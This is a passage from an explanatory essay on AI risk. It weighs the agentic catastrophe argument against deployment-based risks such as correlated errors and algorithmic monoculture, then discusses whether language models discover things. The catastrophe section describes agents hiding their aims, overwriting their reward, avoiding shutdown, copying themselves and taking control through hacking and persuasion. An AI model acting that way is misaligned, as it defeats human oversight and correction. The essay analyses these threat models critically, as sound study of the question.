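Products have moved in this direction. In 2023, Chan and colleagues cited ChatGPT plug-ins for Gmail and the web, and AutoGPT, a program that chained together calls to GPT-4 until it had finished a task. *Deep Research of Deep Research* (Yu, 2026) describes a progression from question answering to assistants and then to general-purpose agents. By October 2026 the subject had a graduate textbook, *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), which includes material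 on agents for shopping, flight operations, medicine and trading. The textbook calls the program that runs the model in a loop a "harness".

This is good evidence for Gwern's prediction that developers would build agents, but it doesn't show that people will hand over every important decision. AI systems often fail, and their failures do damage. Chan and colleagues accept this but expect hype and investment to drive adoption anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety concerns will keep adoption slow where mistakes have serious consequences.

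*AI 2027* and *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* both come from a group called the AI Futures Project. The second replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that the boldest users, not the most cautious, set the pace of adoption. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without any formal decision by a hospital. But a doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan is using it as a tool, so the figure shows how quickly people consult AI rather than how willing they are to let it act. The group's stronger example is AI companies, which face little regulation and have the skills and motive to let agents do their research.

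### The argument for catastrophe

The best-known argument about AI agents is that people could permanently lose control of them and might even die out. Bengio and colleagues make a version of this argument, and so does *AI 2027*. It has four premises.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes developers building agents that are more capable than people within a few years. The scenario was roughly what the AI Futures Project thought most likely, although its authors' median dates for human-level AI were somewhat later. Bengio and colleagues argue, without relying on a particular date, that learning from human text doesn't limit a model to human ability, because it learns from almost everyone's writing at once, can use tools, and can run as many copies that exchange information quickly.

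Narayanan and Kapoor answer that developers can't speed up some kinds of learning. Self-driving cars took more than twenty years because mistakes on the road are dangerous, and knowledge about societies requires slow experiments on people. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. If a human brain can learn from so little experience, self-driving cars took so long because existing programs learn inefficiently, and that can improve.

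**The agents' goals differ from what their developers intended.** One cause is goal misspecification, where the objective is wrong. An agent told to reduce the prevalence of deadly diseases could do so by ending all life. Another cause is goal misgeneralisation, where the objective is right but the agent learns a different one. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a program for collecting a coin that was always at the end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the program ignored it and ran to the end.

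The coin program was weak, so this premise doesn't require much capability. But capability can make the mismatch worse. An imperfect measure usually matches the real aim at first, but matches it less well as an agent gets better at raising the measure. The AI Futures Project's *AI Goals Forecast* considers several goals that a trained agent might end up with, including the one its developers intended, a distorted version of that goal, and reward itself.

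**Almost any goal gives an agent reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown.** An agent can't finish its work if someone switches it off, and money, computers and information help with most tasks. Bengio and colleagues think the problem is most serious for an agent that seeks reward. They compare it to a bear cub that does tricks for fish, then grows up and realises it can take the fish. An AI agent's reward is a number stored in a computer's memory, so a sufficiently capable agent could overwrite it.

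The risk of being shut down affects whether an agent gains by tampering with its reward. Suppose honest work earns a reward of 1 on 60% of steps, and each step counts for 1% less than the one before (γ = 0.99). The expected total is 0.6 ÷ 0.01 = 60. Overwriting the reward earns 1 on every step, for a total of 100 if nobody interferes. If people who notice the tampering have a 1% chance of shutting the agent down at each step, the total falls to 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50. The agent then does better by working honestly, but only until it finds a way to reduce the risk of shutdown. Bengio and colleagues argue that such an agent would hide its aims until it had a workable plan to take control.

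This reasoning applies to an agent that looks far enough ahead and understands that people can switch it off. An agent that considered only the next few steps, or didn't understand its own situation, might never learn this behaviour from the same training. The reasoning also assumes that training gives an agent the goal of getting reward, but the coin program shows that training can give it a different goal.

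**People can't correct the agents.** Agreements between countries or companies usually hold because each side could hurt the other. Bengio and colleagues doubt that people could keep this balance with agents that can copy themselves, break into computers and persuade people better than any human can. Even if friendly AI helped people, defence might be slower than attack. An agent could release an engineered virus in a day, while testing and producing a vaccine would take months.

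Some proponents of this view say that nobody can predict how a superhuman agent would win, just as nobody can predict the moves a chess program will use to beat them. The comparison assumes part of what it is meant to support. A chess program starts with as many pieces as its opponent, whereas an AI agent starts on computers that people own, with permissions that people have granted. The argument therefore needs an explanation of how the agent improves its position. Bengio and colleagues offer a rough one, in which the agent gains resources and skills, then influence through hacking, bribery and persuasion, and finally disempowers humanity.

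| Premise | Does it need strong capability? | Does it need agency? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers build agents more capable than people | Yes | Yes |
| The agents' goals differ from what was intended | No, though capability makes the difference more harmful | Yes, goal-directedness |
| Goals give reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown | Enough to understand shutdown and plan around it | Yes, with a long time horizon |
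| People can't correct the agents | Yes | Yes, including access to computers or people |

The conclusion needs all four premises. If someone gives each premise a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the conclusion has a probability of 0.7⁴, or about 24%. At 90% each, it is about 66%. Moderate disagreements about the premises can therefore become large disagreements about the danger. The probabilities of the premises also tend to rise together, because greater capability makes the first, third and fourth more likely.

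Bengio and colleagues argue for precaution because the harm in their scenarios would be extreme and its probability is unknown. They do not claim that catastrophe is likely, only that nobody has shown their scenarios to be impossible. Whether a catastrophe could also happen without such agents is a separate question.

### The objection that agency is a myth

Critics say that seeing AI as an agent projects an old story onto software. Gopnik's comparison with the golem is one version of this complaint. Others say that talk of AI agency hides the choices of the companies that design the systems and the often exploitative arrangements under which people label data for them.

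Chan and colleagues agree about the human choices but draw the opposite conclusion. If people rule out AI agency in advance, they won't notice when they are giving up control. People remain responsible whether or not AI is an agent. A court can hold an employer liable for negligently hiring someone who then causes harm, without denying that the employee acted.

Defenders of the argument answer the charge of myth-making by saying that their claims are about behaviour and do not require AI systems to have an inner life. Bengio says AI systems "seek" things in the sense that a plant seeks sunlight. A system trained by trial and error acts as if it were pursuing what training rewarded, and describing it this way helps predict what it will do. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of research on the subject, similarly defines deception by its function, as causing false beliefs that benefit the system,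 whether or not the system intends to.

This answers the complaint about consciousness, but it doesn't show that describing a system as goal-seeking will predict what it does in new situations. A plant seeks sunlight, but it doesn't try to stop a gardener from cutting it down. The description works for situations people have observed, and the argument for catastrophe extends it to situations nobody has observed. Before the researchers moved the coin, an observer would have said that the program was seeking the coin, and would have wrongly predicted what it did next. The argument requires agents whose goals stay stable when circumstances change, and only experiments and experience can establish that stability. Critics can therefore stop calling the idea of AI agents a myth and still doubt that such agents will cause a catastrophe.

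Some of the language on the other side also goes further than the behavioural argument supports. Bengio and colleagues advise readers to put themselves "in the shoes of the AI" to anticipate deception, and they compare AI to an invasive species. Both may suggest useful hypotheses, but a person who imagines being switched off adds their own fear of death, which a training objective need not include.

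### Scientist AI

Bengio's alternative is to build capable AI without agency. In the 2025 paper, agency depends on three "pillars": intelligence, goal-directedness, and affordances, which are the actions available to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be very intelligent but has no affordances. Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI needs all three pillars to escape human control, so removing one would prevent most risks of losing control. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would answer questions about the world but have no goals and be able to do little except report probabilities. LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, is developing the idea on the principle that a system can understand the world without preferring one outcome to another.

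*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest version. Its central component, the Predictor, estimates the probability that a statement is true in a given context. It differs from a language model first in how it treats text. As *AI Safety* (2026) explains, if a company says its product is safe, the training data record only that the company said so on a certain date. The Predictor still has to estimate whether the product is safe, and to do so it has to explain why people say what they say instead of learning to imitate them.

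The Predictor also differs in what its training rewards. The objective measures only how well it accounts for a fixed set of data, not what happens after someone uses a prediction. For example, publishing a forecast that a candidate will lose an election may discourage the candidate's supporters and so make the forecast come true. A system rewarded for successful forecasts could learn to exploit this effect, but the Predictor's training gives it no credit for doing so.

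Any actions come from separate code that people can inspect. For example, if an agent proposes installing a software patch, the Predictor estimates the probability that the patch will cause certain harms, and a guardrail blocks it if the estimate is too high. The Predictor could be dangerous if it consistently understated the harm, but it would have to do so in a coordinated way across many questions. If a disaster required it to understate the risk on 20 separate questions, and each error independently had a one in ten chance, the chance of all 20 would be one in 10²⁰. Bengio and colleagues prove a more general result, which relies on assumptions about how training proceeds and how rare dangerous Predictors are.

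Their proof covers only dangers that arise within the Predictor, not mistakes caused by too little data or people who misuse a truthful system. The paper also lists requirements for the step that separates claims from facts, but gives no method for doing it. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes the approach as a bet that AI can get better at explaining the world without becoming an open-ended agent. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* is more sceptical and predicts that a successful Scientist AI would have the same kinds of alignment failure as agents.

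Gwern's argument about competition applies here too. A user could repeatedly ask a Scientist AI what an agent would do to reach some goal, carry out the answer and report the result. Together, the user and the AI would then function as an agent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and propose that a second copy of the system screen the questions and answers. They add that technical safeguards would not be enough without laws and international agreements, because a company or an army could leave the screening out.

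## The case that deployment, rather than capability, makes AI dangerous

Bengio's proposal would make AI safer by changing the kind of system developers build. A third position puts more weight on what people do with a system once it is built. On this view, even a weak system can do great damage when several of the following conditions hold at once: it reaches many people, they delegate a lot of authority to it, its errors tend to occur together, its predictions influence the data people later use to check them, and the people it harms have no alternative.

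### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor develop much of this position in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people have almost the same biology as their distant ancestors, but their tools and knowledge let them change the planet's climate. Likewise, an AI system's power depends on what people connect it to and what they let it decide.

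The fear of losing control of AI is that growing capability will give AI systems more power, and that more power will lead to a loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor think that people who worry about superintelligence are too pessimistic about keeping capable systems from gaining power, and therefore concentrate on aligning powerful systems with human goals. The two would rather let capabilities grow while limiting the power that systems acquire. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that both benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, so there are many points at which to intervene.

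They also compiled a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting what they will do or what will happen to them. Examples include predicting crime, insurance claims and the mistreatment of children. Most rely on simple statistical models, usually regression, which adds up a small number of weighted factors. This supports their view that safety concerns slow adoption, but it also shows that caution about complex models did not stop organisations from using simple ones to make decisions that affect people's lives.

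Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to trust a system with serious tasks only after it has worked reliably on less important ones. One of their own examples shows how this can fail. The medical-records company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors a large number of false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already recognised.

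### Structural risk

Technology can also cause harm when nobody misuses it and nothing malfunctions. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, called this structural risk. Analysts usually sorted AI risks into misuse and accidents, and looked for one person or system whose behaviour could be changed to prevent the harm. Changing the behaviour of one person or system would do little to reduce a structural risk, because the situation pushes everyone towards dangerous choices.

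Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. Armies depended on interlocking timetables, so governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Some scholars think this helped turn a crisis into a general war, although the trains ran as intended. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered.

The pressure can also come from inside a company. Investigators found that an Uber self-driving car that killed someone in 2018 had detected the victim early enough to brake, although commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. A more capable vision system would not have removed these pressures.

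Structural risks can also come from highly capable systems. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also discuss AI that helps one country find another's missiles and submarines. A country that feared losing its ability to retaliate might strike first in a crisis, even if no AI took part in the fighting. Tracking hidden submarines is difficult, so this danger requires considerable capability, though it doesn't require an agent.

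### The arithmetic of correlated errors

Correlated errors are mistakes that tend to occur together because many decisions rely on the same system. Correlation makes the number of errors less predictable without changing the average. Suppose an authority makes N decisions a year and each has a probability p of being wrong. The expected number of errors is Np, whether or not the errors are correlated.

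The variance measures how far the total tends to stray from this average. Each decision contributes p(1 − p). Each decision also has a correlation r with each of the N − 1 others, where r is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always occur together. This adds rp(1 − p) for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs:

Variance = Np(1 − p) + N(N − 1)rp(1 − p) = Np(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)r)

With a million decisions a year and an error rate of 1%, the expected number of errors is 10,000. If the errors are uncorrelated (r = 0), the standard deviation is about 99, so almost every year will have between 9,700 and 10,300 errors. If r = 0.01, the standard deviation is about 9,950. A correlation that small would be hard to notice by comparing a few cases, but it makes the spread a hundred times as large.

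A rare fault can produce this correlation. Suppose the error rate is 0.9% in 99 years out of 100, and a faulty update raises it to 10.9% in the remaining year. The average is still 1%, but there are 9,000 errors in a normal year and 109,000 in the bad one. An appeals office that can handle 12,000 cases a year would cope with the normal years but would need about nine years to clear the cases from the bad one.

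A more capable system would usually lower p, but it might not lower r. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models agreed on more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. The 60% figure is not r, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong. But it suggests that organisations gain less independence than they might expect by buying from different suppliers.

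### Algorithmic monoculture

When many organisations rely on the same or similar algorithms, researchers call it an algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with farmers who all plant one crop and can lose everything to one disease. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that such a monoculture can lead to worse decisions even when nothing goes wrong and the shared algorithm is more accurate than what it replaced.

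In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the applicants using either its own recruiters, who work independently of the other firm's, or a shared algorithm, which gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest person on its ranking who is still available.

Suppose two firms are each hiring one person from the same three applicants, one suitable and two equally unsuitable. Each firm's recruiters rank the suitable person first 50% of the time, second 25% and third 25%. An algorithm does better, ranking that person first 55% of the time, second 25% and third 20%. If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the top two people on the same list, so one of them gets the suitable person 80% of the time.

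If both firms use their recruiters, the first firm hires the suitable person 50% of the time. When it doesn't, the second firm does so 62.5% of the time, either because its recruiters rank that person first or because they rank them second behind someone the first firm has already hired. One of the firms therefore hires the suitable person about 81% of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625). The second firm's separate ranking gives it a chance to avoid the first firm's mistake, which more than makes up for the recruiters' lower accuracy.

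Each firm still does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the suitable person, averaged over hiring first and hiring second.

| | Other firm uses its recruiters | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm uses its recruiters** | 40.6% | 39.1% |
| **Firm uses the algorithm** | 44.4% | 40.0% |

Both firms therefore choose the algorithm and end up at 40.0%, although they would have reached 40.6% if both had kept their recruiters. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that, under two general conditions on how rankings go wrong, there is always some algorithm that is more accurate than the recruiters and still produces this result.

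The loss in this example is small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates how large the loss can get in another model of a hiring market, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that model. These results concern the total value of the outcome, so a particular applicant could still lose a great deal. Kleinberg and Raghavan treat that as a separate concern.

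Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five reject the same good applicant is 0.2⁵, or 0.032%. If they share one system with the same error rate, anyone it rejects is rejected by all five, so the chance is 20%. Among 100,000 good applicants who apply to all five, independent errors would shut out 32 people and the shared system would shut out 20,000, even though each employer's error rate is the same in both cases.

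Raghavan has since questioned how much this kind of example shows about jobs. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that employers keep going down their list of applicants until they fill their vacancies. If the numbers of jobs and applicants are fixed, a shared algorithm leaves the same number of people without work as five separate ones would. Even with separate algorithms, someone whom every firm ranks second may get no job if each firm has one vacancy and a different first choice.

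This objection limits the example of the five employers, but it is weaker where the number of places is not fixed. A lender can approve everyone who passes its credit check, and an authority can pay everyone who qualifies for a benefit. If all lenders adopt a check that wrongly rejects 20% of good borrowers, they need not lend to other people instead, so fewer people get loans.

### Evidence from hiring

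In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied records from pymetrics, a company that screened 3.4 million applicants for 156 employers. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks, and a model for each position recommends them or doesn't. The company reuses the results for 330 days, so one set of games can count against someone at several employers.

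Of the applicants who sought ten positions, 4% received no recommendation from the system, more than if the decisions had been independent. The researchers then ran 939 applicants through 495 of the company's models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52, so no one would have been shut out of every position. But to bring the risk of being rejected from all the positions they sought below 0.1%, applicants would have had to try 25, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

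Bommasani and colleagues compared this with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms. In that experiment, the rate of total rejection matched what independent decisions would produce. Bommasani's team sees the difference as a sign that the extra rejections come from centralised screening. The comparison isn't exact, because the earlier researchers designed their applications to be equally appealing, while some of the real applicants whom pymetrics repeatedly turned down may have been less suited to the work.

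An experiment on language models separates these explanations more clearly. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) gave ten open models a job vacancy and two invented applicants, then asked which applicant to call for an interview. They changed the name and graduation date on one application to suggest a different race, sex or age, but kept the qualifications the same. They tested each model twice, once after pretraining and once after the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

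After the further training, 17.3% of applicants tended to be rejected by at least nine of the ten models, up from 5.6%. Most of the increase came from the models agreeing more about qualifications, which employers would welcome. But the rate was 20.1% for applicants over 40 and 14.5% for younger ones, and qualifications cannot explain that gap. The further training made eight of the ten models less favourable to older applicants. An older applicant can look for a fairer employer if employers' prejudices differ, but that is harder when most of the models share the same bias.

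Shared models can also benefit some applicants. When Kim and colleagues simulated a market with a fixed number of jobs, the people who found work got jobs they liked better if every firm used the same model, because the firms all wanted the same people, who could then choose among several offers. Applying to many firms also helped less. Someone who applied to 30 firms was about twice as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one, compared with about seven times as likely when firms ranked applicants randomly and independently.

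### How a prediction can produce its own evidence

Errors can persist for years if the system's decisions determine what data people collect. Suppose a tax office audits 1,000 small businesses a year, and 5% of restaurants and 5% of builders under-report their income. By chance, the office's old records contain 60 cases involving restaurants and 40 involving builders.

1. A simple risk score learns from these records that restaurants are more likely to cheat.
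2. The office follows the score and sends 800 of its audits to restaurants and 200 to builders.
3. Auditors find cheating in 5% of each group, which adds 40 restaurants and 10 builders to the records.
4. The records now contain 100 restaurants and 50 builders, so the restaurants' share has risen from 60% to 67%.
5. The office retrains the score on the new records. After another year of the same audits, the share is 70%.

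Each year the score predicts that most cases will involve restaurants, and the prediction comes true because the office looked for cases there. Nobody has entered false data, and the mistake doesn't require the score to have a goal. A more powerful model trained on the same records would learn the same mistake, perhaps more precisely.

The office could discover the error by dividing the number of cases by the number of audits, which gives 5% for both trades. It could also audit some businesses at random. Both are harder in hiring, because an employer never sees how well the people it rejected would have done the job.

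The pymetrics system shows how such a loop could arise. The company trained each model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from random people in its database. If the employer then hired only people the model recommended, its future staff would resemble its present staff more closely. The training data for a new model would then confirm the old pattern. Bommasani and colleagues did not test whether this happened.

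### Benefits, corrections and the off switch

Wide deployment multiplies a system's benefits as well as its errors. If clerks would get 3% of a million decisions wrong each year, a system with an average error rate of 1% spares 20,000 people a year. Over a century, the system would make 1 million errors and the clerks 3 million, even if 109,000 of the system's errors came in a single year. Correlated errors are therefore a reason to prepare for a bad year, but they may not be enough reason to keep the clerks.

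Institutions also correct errors. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in US share prices in which automated trading probably played a part. The crash led to new curbs on trading, such as circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when prices cross a set limit. The self-driving company Cruise took more risks than its rival Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind. Audits, monitoring and limits on what a system can access also offer protection. Narayanan and Kapoor have less faith in requiring a person to approve every decision, because that person often ends up approving decisions without checking them properly.

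Having a single system can make correction easier. Hedden and Raghavan note that discrimination may be easier to detect when every outcome depends on one ranking than when it results from many algorithms interacting. An engineer who repairs a shared system repairs it for everyone at once. A major difference between the two kinds of danger is that a weak system, such as a risk score, stops doing harm once the people in charge decide to stop using it, whereas the agents in Bengio's argument might copy themselves elsewhere or plan around the shutdown.

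But markets and regulators have to know that something is wrong before they can respond. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport with social media. After a car crash, investigators can usually work out whether the product was at fault, and the company's reputation suffers. It is much harder to show what a recommendation feed has done to its users. Narayanan and Kapoor think this helps explain why neither markets nor regulators have dealt with the problem well.

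Averages can also hide errors. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended Black applicants often enough to pass the usual US test for discrimination, which compares each group's selection rate with that of the group selected most often. Bommasani and colleagues examined positions separately and found that about 11% failed the test for Black applicants, which an employer could not have known from the company's overall figures.

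Difficult appeals make matters worse because fewer people complain and fewer errors are corrected. Suppose a system wrongly refuses 10,000 people in a million decisions. If 5% of them appeal and half of those succeed, the authority reverses 250 decisions. Anyone who judged the system by its reversals would put its error rate at 0.025%, when the true rate is at least 1%. The people least able to appeal, perhaps because they are ill or can't afford a lawyer, would be missing from this figure. Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal show what can happen when it is hard to challenge an automated accusation.

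A system also becomes harder to switch off once the alternatives are gone, even if it does nothing to prevent its own shutdown, because the people who depend on it have good reason to delay. The positions in the pymetrics data attracted an average of 2,404 applications each, far more than recruiters could read, so an employer that stopped using the software would need another way to shorten the list. An authority that has dismissed its clerks faces a worse choice, because turning off a faulty benefit system could stop the correct payments along with the wrong ones.

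The emphasis on deployment is least convincing for deliberate attacks. Kapoor and Narayanan accept in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt a technology. A criminal group with a very capable hacking tool does not need millions of users or an official's permission. For such cases they argue instead that defenders can use the same tools to find and repair weaknesses first. They want governments to help schools, hospitals and power grids do this, but admit that governments have so far done little.

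The AI Futures Project also rejects the idea that controlling AI systems is enough if their goals are wrong. Its objection concerns how capability leads to power. A benefit formula has only the authority that officials give it, so they can limit its power by changing the rules. But an agent that can find security flaws or persuade people to give it access gets some of its power from its own capability, so limiting deployment is a less reliable way to contain it.

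## Are today's models still like a library?

An agent that can get into other computers on its own doesn't look much like a library. A library doesn't mean anything by the sentences in its books, make discoveries or pursue goals, and people who compare large models to libraries say much the same about models. Since 2024, philosophers, mathematicians and AI researchers have produced arguments and evidence that test these claims.

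### Borrowed meaning

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), Lederman and Mahowald gave the library view a stricter form, which they call bibliotechnism. It holds that language models are cultural technologies and have no beliefs, desires or intentions.

When a biographer writes "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the words have what Lederman and Mahowald call basic meaning, because someone with beliefs and intentions produced them. The same words in a later printing have derivative meaning, because they refer to Shakespeare through a chain of causes that leads back to the biographer. Even if a loose page flies into a faulty photocopier and nobody intends the copies, they still refer to him. But if the wind happens to shape the same sentence in sand, it refers to nobody, because no such chain exists.

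If bibliotechnism is right, anything meaningful that a model writes must derive its meaning from text that people wrote. But models write sentences that nobody has written before, so there is no original to copy.

Lederman and Mahowald defend the library view against this objection by arguing that a new sentence can inherit its meaning from human text even when it is false. They imagine a program that takes a human sentence and replaces the name in it with another name chosen at random. It might produce "Plato was born in 1564", which is false and possibly new, but still meaningful, because its words and structure both come from people, though from different places. Grammar alone would not be enough, since "serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but meaningless. They suggest that a language model passes on intelligibility, meaning that someone could understand the text by the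 ordinary conventions of the language. The model writes intelligible text because it was trained on intelligible text, and would write gibberish if it had been trained on gibberish.

### New names for new things

Lederman and Mahowald think this defence fails for new names. They asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a name for that person and give some facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, grew paranoid, took part in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but nobody in the training text called him Marion Starlight, so the name cannot have inherited that reference.

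Their second case is harder to explain away. A model draws a new picture out of typed characters, names its parts and uses those names to describe the picture. No earlier writer could have referred to these parts, because they did not exist until the model drew them.

If the reference is derivative, some person's intention must lie behind it. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates and find a problem with each.

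| Whose intention might supply the reference | Their objection |
|---|---|
| People who rated the model's answers | Models without this training could probably do the task too |
| The developers | One team might build a model to chat and another might build the same model only to measure how probable sentences are |
| The person who wrote the prompt | A random process could produce the same prompt by chance |
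| The reader | A frog whose croak sounded like "rain", and who croaked only before wet days, would inform people without saying anything |

On a standard theory, anyone who introduces a name must intend to use it to refer to something. The puzzle disappears if models have intentions, and they could have them under interpretationism, which Dennett also held. On this view, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them to it explains its behaviour accurately, in many circumstances and without much effort.

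Suppose someone tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history and asks what Lu is like. The model answers that Lu teaches, holds office hours and reads French. We can predict this answer and many others by assuming the model believes Lu is a professor. Under interpretationism, the early chatbot ELIZA has no beliefs, because its mistakes are easier to predict by treating it as a table of stock replies.

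This test concerns only behaviour, not consciousness. On many philosophical views, spiders and fish have beliefs and desires, so saying that a language model has them too would not imply that it feels anything, or that it is especially intelligent or dangerous.

### Replies to the argument from names

A defender of the library view could deny that the invented names refer to anything. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with this reply, but it implies that text that seems meaningful isn't.

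Another reply draws on the game of twenty questions, in which a model may not have settled on an object until its answers have ruled out all but one. A famous pamphleteer of the French Revolution could be Jean-Paul Marat as easily as Robespierre. Researchers could stop the model after its first sentence about Marion Starlight and have it finish the story many times from there. If the stories ended with different people, the name did not refer to anyone when the model first wrote it, and later sentences settled the reference using descriptions whose meaning the model had inherited. This explanation wouldn't work for a model that wrote "Robespierre" in its working notes before it began. It also works less well for the picture, which exists before the model names its parts.

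In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) argues that people supply everything that makes a model's output count as a statement. They decide whether it is correct, answer for it, and give it any standing it has. On this account, making a commitment means occupying a place in a practice where others can challenge and punish you, and no behaviour, however impressive, could show that a model occupies such a place.

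This defense of the library view makes no prediction about what a model will do, so no new result can contradict it. It also fits chatbots better than agentic systems, whose commands take effect whether or not anyone interprets them.

The argument from names is therefore weaker than it first appears. Lederman and Mahowald say only that it provides some evidence that models have beliefs and intentions. People who reject interpretationism can accept every fact about how models behave and still deny that they have beliefs or intentions. The claim that models transmit knowledge without discovering any is easier to test.

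### The unit distance problem

In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can lie exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give n − 1 pairs. A square grid gives about 2n, because most points have four neighbours and each pair involves two points.

Erdős improved on this by choosing a different unit. The number 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so a circle of radius √65 around a point deep inside a large grid passes through 16 other grid points. Shrinking the grid so that √65 becomes one unit gives about 8n pairs of points one unit apart. Numbers that can be written as a sum of two squares in more ways give even more pairs, but the gain grows very slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, and most experts agreed.

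In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. The model proved that there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, for some fixed δ above zero. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014. The guaranteed number of pairs per point then grows slowly, about fivefold each time n grows by a factor of 10⁵⁰, but it eventually overtakes any gain from Erdős's grids.

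Nine mathematicians, including Sawin, checked the proof and wrote about it in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). The points of a grid correspond to the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Erdős used more and more prime numbers within this one number system, while the new proof keeps the primes fixed and moves through an endless sequence of larger number systems.

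OpenAI's staff chose the problem as part of a collection of Erdős problems for testing the model. The model was a general-purpose one and produced the mathematics in one go. People then used another AI tool to improve the writing, and the outside mathematicians simplified the argument. Sawin, for example, saw that it needed only one prime where the model had used several.

### How original was the proof?

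The theory behind the sequence of number systems was already in the literature. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American (*OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*) that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". Someone who thinks models only interpolate could say the model combined two bodies of knowledge that people had kept apart.

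But existing work gave little reason to combine them in this way. Sawin explains in Alon and colleagues that replacing the grid's number system with another fixed one gives the same result as Erdős's, so nothing suggests that the choice matters. The result improves only when the number systems keep growing. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had tried to build a counterexample himself and had thought of letting the systems grow, but he found the idea daunting.

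The published record also pointed towards the wrong answer, so a system that only reproduced common opinion would have tried to prove Erdős right. Arul Shankar read the model's recorded reasoning and found that most of it was a search for a counterexample. He concluded that current models can have "original ingenious ideas".

Timothy Gowers suggests measuring a proof by the shortest set of hints an expert would need to find it. For the model's disproof, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise the grid, and to try number systems of increasing size. Gowers guesses that the full list is fairly short, and shorter than the list for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof, which settled a related Erdős problem. He was relieved to learn that the model had disproved the conjecture, because a proof would probably have required a major new idea. But he would have recommended the paper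 to a leading journal without hesitation, and he expected AI soon to solve problems that nobody could dismiss as easier than they had looked.

Nobody had a reason to ask the same experts to look for a counterexample, but Melanie Matchett Wood believes that, if asked, they could have found it in about the time they spent studying the model's proof.

These judgements suggest that originality comes in degrees. The proof needed fewer new ideas than some human proofs, but it established something that nobody knew and most experts disbelieved. A library contains the materials for many such discoveries, but someone still has to make them.

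People can easily mistake retrieval for discovery, as happened with another Erdős problem. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, two amateurs announced at Christmas 2025 that a language model had solved it, then learned that Erdős had published the answer in 1977. In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind solved four problems with AI and found forgotten solutions to nine more. A good librarian could have found the nine solutions, but the other four problems had no existing solution to find.

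The amateurs also noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that a problem was unsolved, so they led it to treat the problem as easier. This fits Shalizi's account of prompts, since few descriptions of an open problem are followed by a solution. But a better prompt could get a solution from the same model, so failure on a single prompt is poor evidence that a model can't do something.

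### The Jacobian conjecture

In July 2026, a counterexample that anyone can check with arithmetic settled another old problem, the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches small volumes near each point. If the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map can be undone near every point. The conjecture said that a single polynomial map would then undo it everywhere.

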